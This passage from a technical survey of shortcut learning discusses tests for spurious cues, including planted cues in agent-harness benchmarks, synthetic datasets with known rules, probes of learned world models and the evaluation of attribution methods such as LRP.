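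A better test would keep the original model and shorten the Notri-Fact articles to about 35 words. If the model relies on length, it should start classifying them as real. To check that the cutting itself doesn't cause the change, the investigator could also trim much longer articles but keep them above 100 words.

Haroon reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for the failed transfer and argues that only a simple rule such as length could produce it. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and the counts imply a value of about 0.34. The reported figure matches the F1 for real articles alone. Any model that labels almost every article "fake" would get a similar score, whatever rule it used.

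The evidence for length is weaker still in the other experiments. A model trained on WELFake, an English corpus, also failed on ISOT. Haroon suggests that the longer fake articles in WELFake contributed, but the model received only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article. WELFake articles average 1,127 tokens, so the model could hardly have detected the difference in length. ISOT's publisher cues, already suspect after the split by topic, are a likelier problem for models trained on ISOT.

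For sarcasm, Haroon used TweetEval, a set of tweets, and Sarcasm Corpus V2, a set of longer forum posts. Ironic tweets average 13.8 words and the others 13.7, so length gives a model trained on them little help in telling the two apart. Haroon nevertheless attributes the tweet-trained model's failure on the forum posts to length. The preprint also gives conflicting accounts of this run, reporting in one place that several attempts gave an F1 of about 0.004 and in another that a technical error prevented the run from finishing. A model trained on the forum posts reached an F1 of 0.642 on tweets, not far below the 0.688 of a model trained on tweets.

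### Planting shortcuts in agent tasks

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as searching files for an answer. The program around the model, called a harness, supplies its instructions and memory and controls how it uses tools. Developers can have a second model repeatedly rewrite the harness to raise the agent's score on a benchmark. The first model's parameters stay fixed, but the rewritten harness can contain a shortcut, such as an instruction to look first in the folder where the benchmark usually keeps the answer.

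In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) added such cues deliberately. Their Syn-Ledger benchmark has 320 arithmetic tasks, each with twelve documents, two of which contain the necessary amounts. In the first version, those two documents tend to have short file names, shallow folder paths, early places in the search results, relevant records near the top, and a regular table format. Each of these features is present in seven-eighths of the necessary documents. The second version balances all five features between the necessary and irrelevant documents. The questions, amounts and answers are the same in both versions.

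The table gives accuracy on 208 held-out tasks for the initial harness and two rewritten ones. HarnessEvolve is an existing method for improving harnesses. CHASE, the team's method, uses another model to look for changes in presentation that destroy an improvement, then rejects harnesses that lose too much of their gain under those changes.

| Harness | Cues planted | Cues balanced | Gain over initial harness, planted | Gain over initial harness, balanced |
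|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.89% | 15.22% | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% | 11.70 points | 3.04 points |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% | 5.29 points | 23.08 points |

HarnessEvolve's accuracy fell by 75 points when the cues were balanced, but that drop alone says little about what the rewriting added. The initial harness lost 67 points too. Balancing the cues makes the necessary documents harder to find, and the agent can make only six calls to open files, each of which shows three of a document's six records. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare the gains. With H for the rewritten harness, H<sub>0</sub> for the initial one and R for accuracy, the loss of gain is

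$$\Delta = \big[R_{\text{planted}}(H) - R_{\text{planted}}(H_0)\big] - \big[R_{\text{balanced}}(H) - R_{\text{balanced}}(H_0)\big].$$

For HarnessEvolve, Δ is 8.65 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.40 to 14.90. Most of its improvement depended on the planted cues. For CHASE, Δ is −17.79 points, so its improvement was larger without them. Part of that difference may come from the starting scores, since a harness that starts at 82% can gain at most 18 points, while one that starts at 15% can gain up to 85. This doesn't explain the result for HarnessEvolve, which gained less where it had more room to improve.

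The team found a smaller effect on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. Changing the format of the task descriptions and the order of fields in the tools' output reduced HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.57 to 3.81 points, while CHASE's fell only from 11.43 to 10.48. These figures come from 21 tasks with five runs each, so they are much less certain.

An edit to test examples can reveal a dependence without confirming its suspected cause, as in an experiment on OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. An early CHASE harness had scored 8.16 points higher than the initial one. The model looking for weaknesses proposed that the harness relied on where notes and units appear around a table. The researchers instead changed only the names and nesting of the fields in the search results, and the gain became a loss of 5.10 points. When they later also moved the notes and units,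 the early harness's score did not change further. Changing the format of the search results was enough to undo the gain, and the experiment did not support the explanation about notes.

### Are edited examples a fair test?

A model may fail on edited examples because they are strange, rather than because it uses a shortcut. Cats with elephant skin don't exist, and HANS includes sentences such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", which many people have to read twice. A network may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, as a few of the networks trained on strings of brackets did.

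One control is a placebo edit, which makes the input as strange as the main edit does but leaves the suspected cue alone. To test whether a model uses grass, an investigator could cut the grass out of one set of pictures and an equally large patch of sky out of another. If accuracy is 60% without the grass and 85% without the patch of sky, the 25-point difference is better evidence of reliance on grass than the whole drop from the original score. Zhu and colleagues prepared placebo edits for Syn-Ledger, such as different line endings and extra spaces, but used them only to check that the benchmark was sound. Running the agents on them would have shown how much a change in presentation alone affects the scores.

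In Delaunay's tests, the measured effect of removing words depended on how they were removed. On SNLI pairs, deleting random words lowered the smallest model's probability for its original answer by an average of 0.195. Replacing random words with a placeholder lowered it by 0.297, so the unfamiliar placeholder caused a further drop. For the words that one ranking method had rated most important, deletion lowered the probability by 0.664 and the placeholder by 0.598. The difference between important and random words was 0.469 with deletion but only 0.301 with the placeholder. The important words mattered in both cases, but an investigator who used only the placeholder and didn't test random words for comparison would have attributed the placeholder's effect to the important words.

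The pattern of errors provides another check on whether a model uses a shortcut. A shortcut leads to a particular wrong answer, whereas general confusion should also cause mistakes on items where the shortcut is right. HANS has items where the shortcut is right and items where it is wrong, written in a similar style. But a model might answer "entailment" whenever it is confused, which would produce the same pattern as relying on word overlap. To separate these explanations, a researcher could add sentence pairs in the same style that share few words. A model relying on overlap would answer "non-entailment" on them, while the confused model would still answer "entailment".

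She can also train the model on some edited examples and see whether the problem disappears. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* trained four models on MultiNLI and most types of HANS sentence, then tested them on the types left out. BERT got 98% right on one of these types, but only 8% on sentences like the one about the doctors, the presidents and the tourists. So the problem was not just unfamiliarity with the style of HANS.

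All four models scored 0% on another type of example, which included "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors". The hypothesis follows from the first sentence, so the overlap shortcut would have given the right answer. The models had probably learned from other passive sentences in the training data to associate the passive with non-entailment. Training on edited examples can replace one shortcut with another, so success afterwards doesn't prove that the model has learned the intended rule.

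Researchers can also test people on the edited items. If people handle them easily, the items still contain enough information for the task, as with the repainted pictures, where people nearly always followed the shape. A network may still fail because the items are unfamiliar to it, since people have seen drawings, sculptures and cartoons that the network may never have seen in training.

Natural counterexamples, such as a real photograph of a cow on a beach or the camera-trap images from new sites, avoid the objection because they need no editing. But they rarely differ from the usual examples in only one respect. The cow on the beach may also be farther away or in brighter light than the cows on pasture. Finding the same failure in both natural and carefully edited photographs is stronger evidence than finding it in only one kind.

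## Building datasets whose rule is known

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble with natural and edited test examples by writing a program that generates both the examples and their labels. They choose which features determine the label and randomize all the others, which makes the dataset transparent. A model's good or bad performance on such a dataset has far fewer possible explanations than its performance on photographs or news articles.

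### Three requirements

Courtois and colleagues generate data to find out whether a type of network has a particular ability, such as combining clues from distant parts of an image. They set three requirements for such a dataset:

- The labels are unambiguous, so each input has exactly one correct answer.
- The input contains enough information to work out that answer, so a perfect score is possible.
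- A network can find the answer only if it has the ability under test.

They argue that natural data cannot meet the last two. A photograph of a toy car may look just like one of a real car farther away, so no method could always get the distance right. Photographs also contain many cues that can make up for a missing ability. A network that cannot tell which object is in front of another might still judge distance fairly well by treating objects near the bottom of the picture as close. Designers can control every cue only if the data are very simple.

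### Overlapping rectangles

Their main example is a task in which a network has to estimate depth. Each image is 128 by 128 pixels, and most show ten plain-coloured rectangles that partly cover one another. For every pixel, the network has to output the number of rectangles beneath the visible one.

The images contain three kinds of clue about depth. Two separate patches of the same colour belong to one rectangle. Where one rectangle covers the edge of another, the two edges form a T that shows which is on top. Because every shape is convex, a rectangle that disappears behind another must continue in a straight line. These clues only show the order of two rectangles, so a network has to combine many of them, often across long distances, to work out the depth. Courtois and colleagues wrote an algorithm that does this, which shows that the images contain enough information.

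The researchers tested the U-Net, a common network for tasks that need an output for every pixel. It shrinks the image in steps to 4 by 4 and then enlarges it again, so in principle every output can depend on the whole image. They also added various non-local layers, most of which let a position use information from the entire image in a single step. All versions had about 870,000 parameters unless the table lists a different number.

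| Network | Pixel pairs compared wrongly | Pixels off by a factor of more than 1.25 | Test loss (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net alone | 1.79% | 1.98% | 0.72 |
| With deformable convolutions | 2.43% | 2.83% | 0.94 |
| With global average pooling | 1.47% | 1.51% | 0.60 |
| With global context layers | 1.09% | 1.39% | 0.54 |
| With Lambda layers | 0.47% | 0.64% | 0.28 |
| With Lambda layers and new position coding | 0.50% | 0.58% | 0.25 |

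Lambda layers removed about three quarters of the wrong comparisons while adding only 216 parameters, so the size of the network cannot explain the improvement. The version with deformable convolutions did worse than the plain U-Net, probably because the researchers had to make it much narrower to keep its size the same.

When one rectangle covered the middle of another, the plain U-Net could find the depth on one side but did not carry it over to the piece on the other side. Courtois and colleagues call this a serious deficit. It affected only a small part of the images, since the U-Net compared more than 98% of pixel pairs correctly, but the task was designed for that part.

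Errors caused by ambiguous training data can be mistaken for a weakness of the network. The researchers had removed most images in which the order of the rectangles was unclear. When they trained the same U-Net with those images left in, 7.36% of pixels on the clean test images were off by a factor of more than 1.25, compared with 1.98% when it was trained on the clean data. They describe the network trained on clean data as four times better, which roughly fits this measure, but the test loss improved only by a factor of 2.5.

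The best network still performed poorly when other rectangles hid the T-shaped junctions, and the researchers suspected that its position coding was the cause. They tested this with a second dataset, in which each image is black except for one white pixel and the network has to draw a white square around it. The training images had the pixel at 484 positions near the centre, and the test images at 1,452 positions farther out. One common form of position coding scored 98.7% on the training images (measured by the overlap between the drawn and the correct square) but 24.7% on the test images, so it had learned the task only for the training positions. A coding designed to work the same way at every position scored 100% on both. In the rectangle task, this coding made only a small difference, as the last row of the table shows.

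### Two other designs

Müller and Holzinger (2019), in *Kandinsky Patterns*, generate square images containing simple shapes and define a class by a statement that is true or false of each image. One of their statements requires two pairs of objects with the same shape, where the objects in one pair share a colour and those in the other do not. If K is the set of images for which the true statement holds and K<sub>h</sub> the set for some hypothesis h about it, the images

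$$(K_h \setminus K)\,\cup\,(K \setminus K_h)$$

are exactly the separating examples for the two. The hypothesis "two pairs with the same shape" is too general, and an image in which both pairs match in colour refutes it. "Two triangles in different colours and two circles in the same colour" is too specific, and an image with two pairs of squares and circles can refute that.

*Synbols* (Lacoste, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that draws characters in more than 1,000 fonts. Users can set the font, size, rotation, position and background separately. The program stores these values with each image, so users can split the data into training and test sets by any of these features instead of at random. With a random split, a ResNet-12 network recognised 95.4% of characters. This fell to 82.4% when the test characters were rotated beyond the range in the training set. It was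 90.6% when the training set covered similar ranges of rotation and size but left out certain combinations of the two.

In another test, the same network had to name the font. It was right 39.4% of the time with a random split, but 25.6% on characters absent from the training set. Lacoste and colleagues take this as a hint that the network had partly memorised pairs of characters and fonts. People would probably do worse on unseen characters too, since they would have to imagine how each font draws them.

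### A small generator, worked through

Suppose each image shows one object, which is a circle, a square or a triangle and is red, blue or yellow. The label is 1 if the object is a circle or is red, and 0 otherwise. Red circles and blue triangles will appear only in a separate test, which leaves seven of the nine combinations for training. The program works as follows:

1. It tosses a fair coin to choose the label.
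2. For label 1, it picks a red square, red triangle, blue circle or yellow circle, each with the same probability. For label 0, it picks a blue square, yellow square or yellow triangle.
3. It draws the object's size, its position and the shade of the background without using the label.
4. It draws the image and stores all these values with it.

The training data determine the answers for seven combinations but not for the other two, so 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 rules over shape and colour fit the data perfectly. The table gives the scores of these four rules and three simpler ones.

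| Decision rule: answer 1 for | Random split | Red circles (label 1) | Blue triangles (label 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles and red objects (intended) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Circles and red objects, but not red circles | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Circles, red objects and blue triangles | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Circles, red objects and blue triangles, but not red circles | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Circles | 75% | 100% | 100% |
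| Red objects | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Large objects (half of all objects) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The random split cannot distinguish the first four rules from one another, and the held-out combinations cannot distinguish the intended rule from "circles" or "red objects". Together, the three scores identify the intended rule among these candidates. A model that answers 1 to anything unfamiliar would score perfectly on the red circles but fail on the blue triangles.

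A model that answers 0 for red circles is consistent with its training data. Its score shows which of the rules that fit that data it learned, and the investigator can call that a mistake only because she wrote the generator with another rule in mind. Even if a model gets everything right, she has seen its answers only for these three shapes and three colours, so she doesn't know what it would answer for a purple hexagon.

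Drawing features independently of the label doesn't remove every accidental cue. In 100 images, a light background may easily go with label 1 in 60% of cases by chance. With 10,000 images, that share will usually be between 49% and 51%.

The definition of "size" can also introduce an unnoticed cue. If the program sets the width of each object, a circle covers about 79% as many pixels as a square of the same width, and a triangle that is as tall as it is wide covers 50%. When sizes vary little, a network could recognise the shape by counting coloured pixels, and it would pass every test in the table. Setting the area instead would remove this cue but make the widths differ. The generator's author has to decide which of these differences count as part of shape, then vary the rest.

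### Learning a process from its event log

Researchers have used known rules to examine what networks learn from sequences. Companies record the steps of a business process, such as handling an insurance claim, in event logs and train networks on these logs to predict the next step. In *Can deep neural networks learn process model structure?*, Peeperkorn, vanden Broucke and De Weerdt (2022) asked whether these networks learn the process or just memorise the sequences in the log. They generated logs from six simple processes and trained LSTMs, a type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

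One process has five steps that can happen in any order, which allows 5! = 120 sequences. The researchers removed every copy of one sequence from the log, trained a network on the other 119, and used it to generate a new log as long as the original. They then repeated this for each of the other sequences. If Te is the removed part of the log, Sim the generated log, and Occ(v, L) the number of times sequence v occurs in log L, the generalisation score is

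$$G = \frac{1}{|Te|}\sum_{v \in Te} \min\big(\text{Occ}(v, Sim),\ \text{Occ}(v, Te)\big),$$

where the sum counts each distinct sequence once. If the removed sequence occurred 100 times in the original log and 84 times in the generated one, G is 0.84. Fitness applies the same calculation to the training sequences. Precision compares the generated log with the whole original log, so it falls when a network produces sequences that the process does not allow.

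These scores have a ceiling below 1 because the counts vary by chance. When each sequence occurs about 100 times in two random logs, even a network that had learned the process exactly would score about 0.94.

In a longer follow-up, Peeperkorn, vanden Broucke and De Weerdt (2022) compared two ways of training the same type and size of LSTM. They chose one version's settings by its accuracy at predicting the next step. The other also used penalties on large parameters and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The table shows how well each generalised.

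| Process | Possible sequences | G, settings chosen by accuracy | G, with dropout and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps in any order | 120 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Seven choices between two steps | 128 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Eight such choices, the first determining the last | 128 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Three choices of one step, the other, or both | 64 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Two chains of steps that run in parallel | 126 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
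| Three loops | 27 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

For the process in the first row, the version chosen by accuracy scored 0.96 on fitness and 0.95 on precision, although it almost never produced the missing sequence. The other version scored 0.94 on both. Dropout and penalties tended to lower next-step accuracy slightly, so comparing only accuracy would have led someone to choose the version that generalised worse.

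Despite this improvement, about 41% of the distinct sequences that the second version generated for this process broke the process's rules, compared with 2% for the first version. Precision stayed high because each of these sequences occurred rarely. The researchers also chose the second version's settings using its scores on sequences removed from the first process, which isn't possible with a real log because its missing sequences are unknown.

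A network with a low G may still have learned well from the data. If all 120 orders were equally likely, the chance that one would be missing from 12,000 cases is about 10<sup>−44</sup>. The training log is therefore overwhelming evidence that the process cannot produce the missing order, and a network that never produces it fits the log better than the true process does. G partly measures whether a network learns a simple rule instead of one that fits the log better.

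In the first paper, Peeperkorn and colleagues concluded that processes with parallel steps were especially hard for LSTMs. The follow-up tested this on eleven more processes with different amounts of parallelism and found no relation between parallelism and difficulty. Even the process with no parallel steps had a G of only 0.08 under the settings chosen by accuracy.

### Images from cellular automata

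A cellular automaton fills an image row by row. The state of each cell depends on the cells around it in the row above, according to a fixed table. In the simplest version, a cell is black or white and depends on three cells above it, so the table has 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 entries. With n possible states and k neighbours besides the cell itself, the table has n<sup>1+k</sup> entries. Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, measure the difficulty of a rule by the logarithm of that number,

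$$S = (1+k)\ln n,$$

which is about 2.08 for the simplest automata.

The researchers trained three image networks, VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogleNet, to tell an automaton's images from copies with shuffled pixels. Shuffling preserves the number of cells in each state, so a network cannot use overall brightness to tell them apart. When they retrained VGG19 completely, it learned all 256 of the simplest rules perfectly. The networks began to fail as S approached 10, which corresponds to a table with about 22,000 entries, and accuracy then fell quickly to chance. Retraining the whole network instead of only its last layers raised the limit but did not remove it.

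Lei and colleagues also built images with one automaton on the left and another on the right, so that either half was enough to tell a real image from a shuffled one. A network's accuracy mostly matched its accuracy on the easier rule alone, whichever side that rule was on and even when it covered only a fifth of the image. When both rules were moderately hard, accuracy was lower than for the easier rule alone. They conclude that convolutional networks inevitably favor the simplest pattern that predicts the label well.

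This supports the view that an easy cue can keep a network from learning a harder one, but accuracy alone doesn't show that the networks ignored the harder half. A network that used both halves would also score 100% if the easier half was enough on its own. One could test this by shuffling only the easier half of some test images and checking whether the network still recognised the automaton in the other half. Three networks are also too few to show that a result is inevitable for all networks of that type.

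### Orbits and board games

A model may also predict accurately using a rule that doesn't help with other questions about the same data. Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton's laws also explained the forces. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a trained model adapts to new tasks. It measures the model's inductive bias, meaning the functions the model tends to learn when many would fit a small amount of data.

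#### The probe

Suppose somebody claims that a model trained on games of Othello has learned to keep track of the board. The probe tests this in five steps:

1. The researchers define the state. Two sequences of moves have the same state if they lead to the same board.
2. They assign 0 or 1 to each board at random and create a small dataset of 100 sequences labelled accordingly.
3. They train a copy of the model a little further on this dataset.
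4. The copy predicts the labels of other sequences.
5. They repeat this with 100 random assignments, then compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

If the model uses the board, each copy should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board. For different boards, the answers should often differ. Let m<sub>D</sub>(x) be the prediction for sequence x after training on dataset D, and φ(x) the board it leads to. The two measures are

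$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big),$$

which the researchers rescale so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. Both are necessary, because a model that gives the same answer for everything treats equal boards alike but cannot tell different ones apart.

#### Othello

A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. But it often failed to treat equal boards alike (R-IB 0.703) or to separate different ones (D-IB 0.624). It distinguished boards with the same legal moves less well (0.458) than boards with different legal moves (0.625). When Vafa and colleagues trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors but still had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The models had apparently learned enough about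 the board to choose a legal move, which was all their training required.

They may still have learned something useful about the board. The researchers gave the transformer new tasks that depend on the board, such as predicting which colour has more pieces. It was 95.6% accurate on that task, compared with 75.4% for the same network without training on games. Yet the untrained network had done at least as well on the probe, with an R-IB of 0.708 and a D-IB of 0.843.

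Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores also do better on such tasks, but they omit the signs of the correlations. Calculated from the published scores, all three correlations with accuracy are negative (about −0.5, −0.65 and −0.96), so models with higher scores tended to do worse. Comparing boards by their legal moves gives more convincing evidence about what the models learned than the overall scores do.

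#### Orbits

For the physics experiment, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new systems. They then applied a version of the probe that defines the state as masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies of the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

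They also trained the model to predict gravitational force, which follows

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where G is now the gravitational constant, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses and r is the distance. A program searched for the formula that best matched the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One depended only on a mass and ignored the distance altogether. A simple method that received the true masses and positions gave predictions from which the program recovered Newton's law all five times, so the search itself worked.

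The comparison is not quite fair to the transformer. The simulation left out the pull between planets, which are far lighter than their sun, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on its orbit. The force on the planet still depends on its mass, so the orbit alone doesn't meet the requirement that the input contain enough information. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data. They also ran an experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their movements. The formula was still wrong, so missing information cannot explain the whole failure.

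In a smaller test, three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also made mostly poor force predictions. Each model saw only 10 force values per solar system, and the prompt did not mention that they were forces, so the test is weak evidence about what current models know of physics.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for the cause of the transformer's failure in its inductive biases. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a different type of network recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

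### What simple data can show about real data

An obvious objection to experiments on rectangles and automata is that they reveal little about networks trained on natural data, such as photographs. Courtois and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They note that designers may not be able to identify the abilities a real task needs, that a network built from several good parts may not keep the abilities of each, and that a network with all the right abilities on generated data may still not do well on natural images.

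In a third dataset, the network had to copy a code to every position with the same colour. A change to the Lambda layers raised accuracy on this task from 99.52% to 99.85%, but made the network slightly worse at the rectangle task. The improvement didn't carry over from one artificial task to another, so we can't assume that such improvements carry over to photographs.

Peeperkorn and colleagues defend their simple processes as a minimum requirement, because a network that cannot handle five steps in any order is unlikely to handle a real process with many more. This argument is reasonable when the real data lack other cues, but natural data often contain cues that compensate for a missing ability. A U-Net that fails on hidden rectangles may still estimate depth well in street scenes, except where the familiar cues are misleading.

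Success on such a dataset shows only that a network can learn something when the data require it. On photographs, the same network may rely on an easier cue, as the experiments with two automata suggest. A failure may be due to the training method rather than the type of network. In the process with five steps, G rose from 0.00 to 0.84 when the researchers changed only the dropout and the penalties.

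Generated data can be harder than natural data. A very simple network recognised 98.5% of MNIST's handwritten digits but only 14.8% of the characters in the standard Synbols dataset. Researchers can also make generated data more realistic in steps. When Lacoste and colleagues put natural images into the characters and their backgrounds, ResNet-12's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 81.2%. Because researchers know what they changed at each step, they can tell what caused the drop, which is rarely possible when comparing two collections of photographs.

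### Cues in the generator

People who write a generator can overlook a cue, just as people who build a natural dataset can. In most randomly chosen Othello games, two sequences lead to the same board only if they contain the same moves in a different order. A model could appear to recognise equal boards by checking whether the moves match. Vafa and colleagues noticed this and used only openings that contained the same ten moves, so comparing the moves no longer helped.

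Other problems remain. Courtois and colleagues used the same ten colours in every rectangle image, and acknowledge that networks could adapt to them. In their third dataset, the program picked colours at random from about 17 million, so some were almost impossible to tell apart. This made the labels slightly ambiguous, which probably explains why the best network scored no higher than 99.87%.

Shuffling pixels, as Lei and colleagues did, also means that a network can pass the test by distinguishing the automaton's pictures from random noise, without learning its rule. Complex rules often produce pictures that look more like noise, which may partly explain why networks fail on them. Using images from a second, similar automaton instead of shuffled ones would show whether a network had learned the particular rule.

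An investigator should therefore audit generated data with partial-input baselines and very simple models, as she would a natural dataset. She can do more about the cues she finds in generated data, because the program contains their causes. If a baseline scores above chance, she can find the reason in the code, correct it and generate the data again.

### From the data's rule to the model's rule

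A model can still learn a different rule from the one that produced its data, as the networks trained on strings of brackets did. The transformer trained only on orbits generated with Newton's laws likewise made force predictions that followed other formulas. The investigator therefore still has to test the model on examples where two possible rules give different answers, but she can generate such examples for any two rules that use the features in her program.

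## Checking explanations of a model's decision

An investigator can try to read a model's decision rule from the model itself instead of testing the model from the outside. The usual tool is an attribution method, which assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. With a photograph, she can colour each pixel by its number to make a heatmap, which might show that a classifier relied on the grass. But an attribution method can also be wrong, so she needs a way to check it.

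### How an attribution method works

The simplest method removes one part of the input and records how much the output changes. For a model f, an input x and a part j, the score of that part is

$$e_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } j).$$

A model might rate pictures for "cow" by adding 2 points for the animal's shape and 3 for grass. A picture of a cow on grass then gets 5 points. Removing the grass lowers the score to 2, so the grass contributes 3 points. The same calculation gives 2 points for the shape, and both numbers match the model's rule exactly.

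The method does less well on a model that gives 1 point if it finds at least one of the two cues. As in the earlier tests that removed one cue at a time, a cow on a pasture keeps its point whichever cue is missing, so both cues score 0.

Other methods calculate the scores differently. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution when features are added one at a time to an empty picture, taken over all possible orders. If the model accepts either cue, whichever is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each cue gets 0.5. The table gives the scores of shape and grass for a cow on a pasture, with "accepts either" written as min(1, c + s) and "requires both" as max(0, c + s − 1).

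| Method | Adds 2 for shape and 3 for grass | Accepts either | Requires both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 2 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient | 2 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 2 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

All these numbers are correct, but they measure different quantities, which are equal only when a model simply adds up its cues. Even correct scores may not identify the model's rule. For example, Shapley values are the same for a model that accepts either cue and one that requires both, although the two models classify every cow on a beach differently.

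### The copyright tag

The best-known success of an attribution method comes from a 2019 paper by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One is a deep neural network, and the other is a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patterns of light and dark and passes the summary to a linear model. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

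The researchers examined both with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and distributes it backwards through the model until it reaches the pixels. If unit j has relevance R<sub>j</sub>, and z<sub>ij</sub> is the amount that unit i contributed to it, unit i receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes 4 back to the first input and 2 to the second. Each unit passes back all of its relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

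In one horse picture, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the dataset and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The tags were distinctive of that class, and nobody had noticed them before.

They then edited some pictures to confirm the suspicion. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". They had used the heatmap to find the tag, but the edits were the real evidence that the classifier used it.

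The copyright tag was only one of the cues the classifier used to recognise horses, though people often retell the story as if it were the only one. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so a classifier that relied on tags alone could not have scored 80%. To find the classifier's other strategies, the researchers computed heatmaps for all the horse pictures, shrank them to a common size and used a program to group similar ones. Two groups centred on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. A third centred on horses with riders, and a fourth on wooden hurdles and other riding scenery.

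Grouping the heatmaps also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had filled the margins of each picture by repeating its border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. Changing how the margins were filled strongly affected its output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

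### Why a plausible explanation proves little

On an opaque dataset, nobody knows the correct explanation of a model's decision, so investigators tend to judge an explanation by whether it shows the features they expect the model to use. This is circular, because they wanted the explanation to find out what the model uses. For example, they test a heatmap that highlights the corner of a horse photo because it looks suspicious, but probably don't test one that highlights the horse. A method that simply marked the most prominent object would also highlight the horse, whatever the model had used.

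The same study also looks at networks learning the video game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. As the networks learned, LRP assigned more and more relevance to the area where they dug a tunnel through the wall, while gradient maps of the same networks assigned no relevance to the tunnel. Lapuschkin and colleagues prefer LRP partly because its maps are clearer and fit the game better. This is reasonable, and the networks did dig tunnels, but nobody had an independent record of which pixels had determined the moves.

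*Zorro* (2021), a paper on explaining networks that process graphs, compares collecting the true explanation to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about". *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) cites a survey in which one in three papers on explanation methods relied only on anecdotal evidence. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 measures for evaluating explanations. It adds that several studies have found many of the common measures unreliable, largely because there was no correct answer to compare them with.

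Transparent datasets can provide a known answer to check explanations against. If a program sets which features determine the label, researchers can test whether an attribution method finds those features.

### Images with known informative pixels

Clark and colleagues built images of 64 by 64 pixels that contain T-shaped and L-shaped pieces, each made of four squares, on a noisy background. They set four problems:

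- The image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- The pieces and positions are the same, but the piece multiplies the background values instead of adding to them.
- A T or an L appears anywhere in the image, in any of four orientations.
- Both pieces are always present, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether they match. Neither piece alone predicts the label.

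Each of the four problems came with three kinds of background (independent noise for each pixel, smooth noise, and photographs from ImageNet), which made twelve datasets of 40,000 images. The researchers trained a linear model on the first problem and two types of neural network on all four. Average test accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 100%. They then applied sixteen attribution methods to images that the models had classified correctly.

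To score a heatmap, they calculated how far its weight would have to move to lie on the correct pixels. If EMD is the smallest total cost of moving it and δ<sub>max</sub> the largest distance between two pixels, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{EMD}}{\delta_{\max}},$$

so a perfect heatmap gets 1. For comparison, they also scored four maps that use no information about the model, including random numbers and a Laplace filter, which simply marks edges in the image.

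On smooth backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the third and fourth problems. It had an advantage there because the pieces have much sharper edges than the background. But the result shows that a map can look like a good explanation of a model without containing any information about it.

Most methods also did worse on smooth noise than on independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables, which are features that have no relation to the label but help a model interpret other features. Suppose pixel a contains the signal plus the lighting, and pixel b contains only the lighting. Nobody could predict the label from b alone, but a model can recover the signal by calculating a − b. Smooth noise creates many such pairs, because neighbouring background values are similar.

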